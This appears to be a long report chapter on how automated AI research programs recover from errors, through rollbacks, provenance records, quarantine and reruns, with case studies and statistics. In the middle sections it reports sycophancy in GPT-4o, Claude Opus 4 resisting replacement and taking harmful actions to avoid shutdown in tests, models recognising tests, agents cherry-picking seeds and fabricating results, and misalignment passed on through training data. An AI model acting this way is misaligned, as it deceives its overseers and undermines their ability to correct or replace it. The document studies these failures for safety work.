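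Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever their cause. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on market access.

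Other remedies can backfire too. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, during which a risky method of shedding traffic caused further failures. They advise teams to test recovery methods before an emergency and to take large risks only when an outage is severe enough to justify them.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

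OpenAI had a more successful rollback in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. Evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

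The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. All users had the old model back about five days after the release began.

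The explanation came later and changed as OpenAI learned more. In a short first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer postmortem of May 2 describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

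OpenAI did not need that explanation to fix the problem. If several changes caused it together, removing them one at a time would have been slow, but restoring the previous model removed them all at once. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on this kind of failure in software, major outages in which no single component fails.

The rollback could not undo the effect of conversations people had already had with the faulty model, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI rolled the update back quickly because users could see the fault. If an update had made the model slightly worse at designing experiments, most users would not have noticed, and OpenAI might have kept that update for months.

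### Errors without symptoms

The faulty filter in the invented example would have passed a staged release, because its only visible effect was to raise the test score by two points. If half of the agents had used the filtered data and the other half the old data, the first group would have looked better, because both groups would have taken the test whose answers had leaked. An automatic system would have kept the filter and might have reverted a later change that removed the leaked answers, because that change would have lowered the score.

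Revert-first rules work in research with reliable measurements and quick results. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains small language models and rolls back whenever performance drops. On CLINC150, a test of sorting users' requests by purpose, the system added 17 training examples to fix two remaining failures, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. The system dropped the examples without trying to compensate with more data, and nobody had to know why they had lowered accuracy.

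More data does not correct a misleading measure. The simulations in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) include an evaluator that overrates agents' updates to themselves. When it overrated them enough, a naive rule adopted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a stricter rule adopted none. The naive rule's count did not change when the sample grew from 5,000 to 80,000.

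Another approach is to look for weak evidence instead of bad outcomes. *AION* (2026) describes software for analyzing data over time that reopens an analysis if an agent keeps tuning one strategy without learning anything new, or tries to finish without adequate validation. This can catch careless work before it does harm. It would probably miss the faulty filter, because the agent tested its idea and reported the result accurately.

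Research errors can also take a long time to appear. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of the work it tests. That is a few seconds for a web page, but for a change to training data it may be the time needed to train a large model and discover that it reasons worse than its scores suggest. If this takes three months, the program that delivers 500 results a week will have produced about 6,500 more by then. The company could keep the change away from other agents until then, but it would lose much of the speed that automation provides.

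### No version known to be good

A software team can usually trust last week's version because customers were using it without trouble. An older research checkpoint has no such record, and it may contain the same error as the current version or a different one that nobody has found. If a company keeps its checkpoints for 30 days and discovers an error 90 days after it was introduced, every remaining checkpoint contains it.

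If the company has kept older checkpoints, it can use binary search to find where the error entered. It tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that cannot contain that point, and repeats. With a year of weekly checkpoints, this takes at most six tests. But each test has to detect the error, so someone must already know what to look for.

When an error comes to light late, the team therefore has to diagnose it before rolling back, at least well enough to date it, or it cannot know how far back to go. It can halt the affected work in the meantime, as Knight should have done. A complete explanation can still wait. In the invented case, the team would need to learn that test answers entered the data on Monday, but not which line of the filter let them in.

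### Work built on the error, and people who remember it

After three months, a full rollback is a large change because the company loses all 6,500 results that came after the error, including the sound ones. It also loses any repairs made in that time. For example, if Anthropic restored its codebase to a date before its recent security fixes, it would reopen the holes they closed unless someone reapplied the fixes.

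With good provenance, the company could reverse just the decisions that relied on the bad result. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that this is the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Most do not record what an agent relied on when it acted, so if a stored fact turns out to be false, nobody can list the decisions it affected.

People's memories are harder to restore than files. The researcher who read a line about the filter on Monday may believe for years that removing near-duplicates improves reasoning. They may suggest it in a meeting or choose a project because of it, even after the report is removed from the shared findings. Software rollbacks rarely have this problem, because few users form beliefs about the version being replaced.

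Restored agents have the opposite problem. An agent restored to Sunday has no memory of the faulty filter and may well propose it again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) deals with a similar cycle, in which a system retrains a model, rejects it, and retrains it under the same conditions. Its method makes the system wait after a rollback before retraining. If corrupted data caused the rollback, nothing can override the wait, but if the new model was merely worse, the system can end the wait early. A research program could instead add a note to the restored findings explaining what the filter did and why people withdrew it.

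Rolling back first works well for recent changes whose effects people can measure independently, such as a new setting in a training run or a code change that slows the experiments. It works poorly for an old finding, especially if hundreds of other results depend on it.

### What has to be saved together

A research checkpoint has several parts, and restoring only some of them can bring the error back. For example, the team in the invented case could bring it back by restoring Sunday's checkpoint but leaving one part as it was on Thursday.

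| Part left at Thursday's version | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A model trained on the leaked answers keeps scoring too high. |
| Training data | The next model learns the leaked answers. |
| Code | The filter runs again and recreates the faulty data. |
| Evaluation sets | If someone changed a test during the week, the team cannot compare scores with Sunday's. |
| Accepted findings | Agents read Monday's report and act on it. |
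| Agents' memory and instructions | Agents continue plans that rely on the false result. |

Sunday's test did not reveal the problem. The team should keep it in the evaluation sets to check that the restored model scores what it did before, and add any new test that exposed the error.

The saved parts also have to work with the tools around them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends a recovery package that includes earlier settings, the versions of tools and connected services, and the steps needed to make stored memories readable again. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well AI agents recover from errors, checks each restored environment before the agent may act. It compares recorded outputs, stored values and hashes, which are short codes computed from data and change if the data changes. Even after these checks, repeating the same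 commands can produce a different result, for example when one depends on the network.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo what agents have done outside the system, such as sending an e-mail, making a payment or publishing a paper. The practical remedy is to identify such actions beforehand and control them more strictly. For example, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that Google requires every tool for agents working on its live services to offer a dry run, which predicts what an action would do before the agent carries it out.

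AI companies already preserve some of these parts. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the interests of users who value a particular model, research on past models, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. Keeping the weights also helps with recovery from research errors, since Anthropic could bring back an older model if it lost confidence in a newer one, though the company does not list this among its reasons.

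Anthropic has publicly committed to keeping model weights and the records of interviews with retiring models. The commitment does not mention training data, code, evaluation sets or research findings. Anthropic may well keep these for other reasons, but the materials it has promised to keep would not be enough to restore a research program. With only the old weights, it could run the old model again, but that model would work with the current code and read the current findings.

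### When the system resists

A rollback replaces one model with another, and some models have resisted replacement in tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4, when it faced replacement in fictional scenarios, argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but took harmful actions to avoid being shut down when it had no other options. Anthropic gives this as one reason for its commitment to keep models' weights, since a model might resist less if it knew about the commitment.

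A sufficiently capable misaligned system might prevent its own replacement, as Lermen warns. Automated research gives such a system opportunities to do so, because agents may maintain the storage that holds the checkpoints and the software that restores them. A research company could make tampering harder by storing checkpoints the way Amazon stores its deployment packages, which cannot be changed after they are created and have a checksum that reveals any damage. It could also keep the checkpoints on machines that its agents cannot reach. These measures would protect the saved copies, but they would not help if the system persuaded people that they had no reason to use them, or if a copy of the system was already running elsewhere.

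The older model may not be safe either. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognized a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of recognition, misaligned behavior increased modestly. A model can therefore pass its tests partly because it recognizes them, and a company that returns to an earlier model because of its test results may restore the fault it wanted to remove.

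## Tracking where results came from so they can be discarded

With a good record of where its results came from, a company can discard only the results that relied on a faulty one instead of rolling everything back. This works if someone acts before the error has spread and the record covers the ways one result can influence another.

### What a provenance record contains

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general standard for such records, *PROV-DM*, in April 2013. *PROV-DM* describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a model or a report. An activity, such as a training run, uses some entities and produces others. The standard calls whoever bears responsibility an agent, so the word covers people and organizations as well as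 AI agents.

Together these form a graph, a network of points with arrows between them. In the invented case of the faulty filter, an arrow leads from Monday's report to the evaluation that produced it. Arrows lead from the evaluation to the reasoning test and to the small model. The path continues from the model to its training run, then to the filtered data, the filter, and the agent that wrote the filter.

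The arrows run from a product to its sources. This makes them suited to finding which source files a report came from, an example given in the documentation for prov, a software library for such records. Discarding results instead requires finding which reports came from a given file. Software can do this by following the arrows in reverse, but only if every agent recorded its sources as it used them.

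Software developers sign their records of how a program was built so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. In a system called in-toto, the project owner signs a list of the build steps and who may carry out each one. Each step then produces a signed record with hashes of its input and output files, which exposes any change made to the files between steps.

SLSA, a software security framework, grades how far a record of a software build can be trusted. At its first build level, the developer supplies a statement showing that the build went as expected. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign the statement. At the third, the service must also be hardened against tampering.

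The second level matters most for automated research because an agent that writes its own provenance may leave something out, by mistake or on purpose. The platform that runs the experiments should write the record instead. Even then, a signature shows only where a result came from, so the faulty filter's record would have shown nothing wrong.

Public research systems are still some way from this kind of tracking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released either the random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a result. These figures cover only what developers published, and companies may keep better records privately. Some older systems did better. The paper notes that the Robot Scientist program,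 which automated experiments on yeast genes two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and where they came from in a machine-readable form.

### The discard procedure

With a complete graph, a company can discard the consequences of an error in four steps.

1. **Mark the suspect source.** This can be a single result, a dataset, a piece of code, or everything a particular model produced.
2. **Follow every dependency forward.** List everything that used the source, then everything that used those results, and continue until the list stops growing.
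3. **Quarantine the whole list.** Agents and people stop using these results before anyone has judged them.
4. **Release, redo or delete.** Release what holds up without the suspect source, redo what is worth the expense, and delete the rest.

Software can carry out the second and third steps in minutes, because they require no judgment about individual results. The fourth step takes longer, but it goes faster if people start close to the source. In the invented example, someone could repeat Monday's comparison with a test whose answers had not leaked. If the filter still improved the model's reasoning, the company could release most of the list at once. If the improvement disappeared, the company would remove the filter from the data pipeline, repeat the tuning experiments on the old data, and return to the competing idea that an agent had dropped.

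The evidence for releasing a result must not depend on the suspect source. For example, a second reasoning test would wrongly clear the filter if the test's answers had leaked through the same web pages.

When people know of several bad results but not their source, they can trace each one backward and look for something that all of them used. If three unrelated models trained on the filtered data and fail in the same way, the filter is a plausible cause. So is any other code the models had in common, which may be a long list in a company with one shared codebase.

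### How fast an error spreads

Suppose 1% of first-generation results are bad, and each result in the next generation relies on five earlier ones picked at random. A new result is unaffected only if all five are sound, which has a probability of 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so about 5% of second-generation results are affected. The affected share rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, in the third generation and 1 − 0.99¹²⁵, or about 72%, in the fourth.

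Checking results before release slows this down only slightly. The last column below assumes reviewers catch four out of five bad results in the first generation.

| Generation | Share reached if 1% start out bad | Share reached if 0.2% start out bad |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.2% |
| Second | 5% | 1% |
| Third | 22% | 5% |
| Fourth | 72% | 22% |
| Fifth | 99.8% | 71% |

Removing 80% of the bad results delays their spread by one generation, because each result relies on five others and the share of results affected grows almost fivefold per generation at first.

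A result that relies on a bad one may still be true, so these figures are shares of work in doubt, not of false results. The calculation also leaves out new errors, which would make the figures higher. Real dependencies are not random. Agents working on one topic mostly use each other's results, which can confine an error for a while, but a faulty filter in the shared data pipeline affects every new model at once.

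If a generation takes a day, a company that acts on Tuesday has to quarantine 5% of that day's work. If it waits until Thursday, it has to quarantine 72%, and discarding selectively is hardly different from rolling everything back to Sunday. New results should therefore start in quarantine and be used only after vetting, instead of being quarantined once someone becomes suspicious.

If this rule is applied strictly, agents in the program that delivers 500 results a week to reviewers who can check 50 can build on only a tenth of what they produce. A looser version lets agents use unvetted results in a separate workspace, where everything they derive from those results must also stay. Nothing from the workspace enters the accepted findings, the shared code or a large training run until the results behind it have passed review. When a result fails, the company deletes everything derived from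 it and loses the computing time, but it does not have to correct any accepted findings.

The company also has to decide what counts as relying on a result. An agent may read 200 reports before it designs an experiment and cite three of them. If the record lists only those three, it may miss a report that shaped the design. If it lists all 200 and 1% of reports are bad, 87% of new results will be linked to at least one bad report after a single generation (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). One compromise is to record separately which files an experiment loaded and which reports its agent read. The company could then quarantine every result whose experiment loaded a suspect file, and check a sample of those whose agent only read a suspect report.

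### The University of Minnesota patches, 2021

In April 2021, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, proposed discarding a large body of code because of where it came from. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had been testing whether deliberately flawed code could get past the kernel's reviewers. According to an account by the news site LWN, reposted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers sent five patches (proposed changes to the code) from two accounts under false names. Three contained real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those three. Months later, another developer at the university submitted a buggy patch that came from an experimental analysis tool, and maintainers suspected the deception was continuing.

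Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, proposed to revert 190 changes sent from University of Minnesota e-mail addresses and to review another 68 by hand. He wanted to remove the code first, after which he and other developers would examine the changes and resubmit any valid ones. A week later, he was working through 79 patches that the software could not revert automatically, which often happens when later changes have altered the same lines.

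An e-mail domain was a poor way to mark the suspect code. The developer Doug Ledford, quoted by Ts'o (2021) on the kernel's mailing list, called the 190 patches collateral damage and objected that the reverts missed the addresses that had sent the malicious ones. Many of the 190 had fixed small faults, such as memory leaks and missing error checks, which would have returned if the patches were removed. Ts'o answered that the reverts were going through normal review and that reviewers were asking to keep quite a few of the original patches. On the same day, Cook (2021) wrote for the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board that the vast majority of the patches seemed to have been in good faith.

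The bulk discard thus became a detailed review. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the board's findings on 435 changes:

| Finding | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later changes | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

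Discarding all 435 would have removed 349 sound changes to get rid of 39 faulty ones, or about nine sound changes for each faulty one. Mott reports in *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* that Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches and added correct fixes so that nothing was lost.

Nearly all of this code was submitted in good faith, but the review prompted by suspicion of bad faith found 39 faults that the original reviewers had missed. Without a similar review of patches from elsewhere, nobody can tell whether 39 is an unusual number.

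The review took two weeks, with more than 80 developers helping and averaging about five changes each. It was feasible because most patches were short and an expert could judge them by reading the code. Readers commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about whether to revert patches before reviewing them. One wanted to immediately revert everything suspicious, even if only by association, until someone had cleared it. Another replied that nobody could blindly revert 400 patches made over several years.

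### The Dookhan cases, 2012 to 2017

People often had no way to check the suspect work of Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory that tested drugs for criminal cases. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) recounts that for two to three years she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results as if she had tested them all. She also admitted turning negative samples positive on at least a few occasions. She had tested samples in more than 40,000 cases.

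Dookhan's cases could be identified from the laboratory's records because she had signed a certificate in each, but the records did not show which tests she had really carried out, and the court noted that she might not be able to say either. It therefore presumed misconduct in every case where she had signed as an analyst before the conviction. It excluded defendants who had pleaded guilty before she signed, since her result could not have influenced their plea. Convictions for other crimes also stood. In terms of a provenance graph, the court marked one agent and followed the arrows forward to the convictions that relied on her.

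Defendants still had to seek relief one by one, which was far too slow. In a concurring opinion, Justice Lenk wrote that in five years the state had dealt with fewer than 2,000 of some 20,000 cases. At that pace the rest would have taken at least another 45 years. Prosecutors mailed about 21,000 letters to defendants, and within two months the recipients had filed 20 motions. The court later found the letters wholly inadequate. In a statement published by the ACLU, the state's public defenders argued that finding lawyers for more than 24,000 cases would be impossible in any reasonable time.

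The court nevertheless refused to dismiss all the cases at once. It gave prosecutors 90 days to drop every case on their lists that they would not or could not prosecute again. To keep a conviction, a prosecutor had to certify that evidence independent of Dookhan, such as a new test of the sample, could prove what the substance was. In April 2017, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases. According to an ACLU of Massachusetts count cited in the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to Vacate 21,587 Drug Conviction Cases*, this was 98.5% of the eligible cases, which leaves about 330.

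Nearly all of the convictions stayed in place while each defendant had to act to undo their own. Requiring prosecutors to act if they wanted to keep a conviction broke the deadlock, and they gave up nearly all of the convictions within three months.

Nobody knows how much sound work the state threw away. Dookhan did test some samples properly, and many that she never tested were probably the drugs she reported, so a large share of the dismissed convictions may have been correct. Still, the loss was smaller than one might expect from the number of dismissals, because about 62% of the drug convictions were for possession alone and virtually all of the defendants had already served their sentences. A wrongful conviction, though, could still get someone deported or make them lose a home or a job.

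Marking Dookhan's work also missed problems elsewhere in the laboratory. ABA Journal's *Convicted chemist 'sole bad actor' at Mass. crime lab* reports that the state's inspector general questioned 2,300 tests by other chemists. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General found that when the laboratory ran a sample several times, the chemists who were supposed to confirm the first result sometimes disagreed with each other.

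A company that learns one of its models has been producing bad research can quarantine everything the model contributed to and then follow either example. If experts can judge each item quickly, as they could with the kernel patches, the company should have them review the items, because most may be sound. If they can't, it can use the Massachusetts rule and keep only what independent evidence supports. The second approach is more realistic for a backlog of 1,800 results that nobody has read. It also requires anyone who wants to keep a result to justify it, which helps counter an organization's reluctance to discard anything.

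### Influences that the record misses

A provenance graph contains only what people or agents recorded, so it misses ideas that people remember and pass on. Decisions not to do something are also easy to miss, since they produce no file. A company can require agents and people to write a short note whenever they abandon an idea, listing the findings that led to the decision. It can also ask people to list the results that led them to start a new project, but they will not remember all of them.

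Models can also influence each other through data that looks irrelevant to people. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) demonstrated this. The researchers gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time, while the student did so more than 60% of the time.

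Teachers passed on harmful traits in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers filtered its number lists further to remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model. Teachers also passed on traits through code and written reasoning.

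The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain the result. If the two models start from the same weights and the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. Their experiments were artificial, with simple traits and narrow data, and do not show how strong the effect is in ordinary AI development. But the main condition, a shared base model, is common, because a company often makes many models from the same base and uses some of them to produce training data for others.

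Harmless-looking content is therefore not a sufficient reason to release a dataset from quarantine. If people have marked a model as suspect, everything it generated, even lists of numbers, should stay out of the training data for any model built from the same base. This requires a record of which model generated each dataset, which filtering the text cannot replace.

### Removing what a model has learned

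The surest way to remove what a model has learned from bad data is to retrain it from an earlier checkpoint without that data. Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to get the same result with less computation.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training data into parts in advance, training a separate model on each part, and combining the models' answers. With ten parts, removing one document means retraining only one of the ten models, and this removes the document's influence completely. The method saves little when an error has spread through the data. If 50 copies of the leaked web page are scattered at random, the chance that any given part contains none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the company would probably have to retrain all ten models. Developers also normally train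 a large language model as a single model on all of the data.

Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but the information often remains in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied such methods to sets of facts and then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the other facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. A model in a research program is often trained further, so a company could restore information it thought it had removed without noticing.

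A more durable approach is to transfer the model's behavior to a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed a capability in one model, then trained a student model on its outputs, starting from random weights. The student learned the first model's remaining behavior and was much harder to retrain in the suppressed capability. Random starting weights should also protect against the subliminal effect, which depends on both models starting from the same weights. This approach takes a lot of training, though less than starting over with clean data.

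These methods work only if someone can specify what to remove. A company can specify leaked test answers once it has found them, but not an unknown trait that a model picked up from another model's number lists. If the provenance record shows that a suspect model wrote some of the training data, the company's safest choice is to go back to a checkpoint from before that training.

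## Rerunning research from an earlier checkpoint

Quarantining a disputed result takes it out of use but does not settle whether it was true. People who cannot judge the argument for it can restore the program to a checkpoint from before the result, give the same question to agents that have not seen the answer, and compare the new answers with the old one.

In the invented case, the company would restore Sunday's data, code and findings, which do not include Monday's report. It would then ask several new agents whether removing near-duplicate documents improves a model's reasoning. Each agent needs its own sealed copy of the restored system. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents analyze the same stock-market data. They isolated each agent because, in trial runs without isolation, agents had found and copied each other's output.

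The question should not reveal which answer anyone expects. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected about 5,000 analyses of three datasets from AI agents with different instructions. Agents told to search hard for supporting evidence found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference.

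Asking the original agent to check its own answer cannot replace a fresh start. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that repeated readings of one line of reasoning share most of its history, so if that history is wrong, the readings will all be wrong.

### Three kinds of rerun

Reruns differ in how much of the original work they keep.

| Rerun | What it keeps | Errors it can expose |
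|---|---|---|
| Re-executing the code | Code, data and random seeds | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files |
| Repeating the experiment | The written method | Coding bugs, lucky seeds, quirks of one dataset |
| Redoing the whole inquiry | Only the question | A poor choice of measure, method or analysis |

Re-executing Monday's code would produce the same two-point gain. Repeating the experiment would probably expose the bug, unless the agent writing a new filter from the report's description made the same mistake. Redoing the inquiry could also expose it if an agent chose a different reasoning test. No rerun exposes an error older than the checkpoint, because every run inherits it.

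Re-execution takes few resources and catches some failures, such as made-up results, which some of Bertran and colleagues' agents confidently reported in pilot runs. But a result that passes can still depend on choices made in the analysis. Gao and Xiao reproduced the main estimates of ten papers from a management journal, then had agents analyze the same data in 1,755 other ways that a separate agent had vetted. For two of the papers, none of these analyses supported the published conclusion. The most support any conclusion received was 78% of analyses, for one of two outcomes in another paper. Gao and Xiao caution that a conclusion can be sensitive to such choices without being wrong.

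Repeating an experiment shows whether a finding holds outside the setting where an agent found it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes nine Claude agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. One of their best methods gained half a point when Anthropic tried it on a production model, which was within the noise. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Some agents also repeatedly chose the random seeds that scored best, which rerunning the experiments with new seeds would expose.

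### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each run has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong answer. If the runs err independently, the chance that three are all wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Suppose 30% of the error comes from a cause shared by all runs, such as a flawed test that every agent uses. With probability 0.03, this cause is present and every run is wrong. Otherwise, each run errs independently with probability *q*. Since each run's total chance of error, 0.03 + 0.97*q*, must equal 0.1, *q* is about 0.072. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³, or about 3.04%, which is about 30 times as high as before.

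The last column below gives the chance that an answer is wrong when every run agrees on it. It assumes a yes-or-no question, so runs that are wrong all give the same answer.

| Runs | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with the shared cause | Unanimous answer wrong, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
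| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Adding more runs after the first three hardly changes the chance that all are wrong, and it makes unanimity slightly weaker evidence that the result is right. When the shared cause is present, all ten runs agree every time. Without it, three runs all agree about 80% of the time but ten runs only about 47%, because with more runs, at least one is more likely to make a mistake of its own.

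Reducing how much of the error comes from the shared cause helps much more than adding runs. If the shared cause accounts for 10% of the error instead of 30%, three runs are all wrong about 1.1% of the time.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output, which works well if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson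 ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and an early analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there. They also noted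 that their result came from one application and did not mean that voting was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would have been expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

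Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. In each of the three languages, there were exactly 419 inputs on which several programs failed together, so voting had apparently removed only the errors that programs did not share.

### How often different models make the same mistake

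Language models overlap in the same way on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models may therefore still be poor checks on each other.

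More recent tests also find that models make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. People's errors seem more independent, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

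Rerunning a single model is an even weaker check. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) asked each of twelve models 1,700 questions eight times, changing the order of the options. Each model gave the same wrong answer every time on between 12 and 27% of the questions. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) estimates that, on questions with no single correct answer, a panel of 16 models was equivalent to about 1.7 independent voices, while one model asked repeatedly was equivalent to 1.4.

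Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty answer keys, because when a key is wrong, models that all answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between models from six companies, which fell to 0.21 after a provisional regrading. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models had agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, and the other four were real shared errors. In one of these errors, all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, as chemists usually do, but the question required it per gram.

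*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) lists the likely causes of such overlap, including shared weights, training data and research methods, and warns that the overlap can make safety assessments overconfident.

### When the same data give different answers

Even careful researchers often disagree. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. The teams made different but reasonable choices about which variables to include and how to model them.

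Researchers' beliefs may influence such choices, though the evidence is mixed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites a study in which researchers analyzed the same data, and those opposed to immigration tended to find that it reduces support for the welfare state, while those in favor tended to find the opposite. But Bertran and colleagues note that analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly linked to their results in the soccer and social-policy studies.

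AI agents disagree for similar reasons. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it grew by about 6% a year, while agents that counted shares found it shrank by about 5%. Both measures are defensible. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it imitated took roughly 27 person-years.

The agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams did. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams chose. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to this difference.

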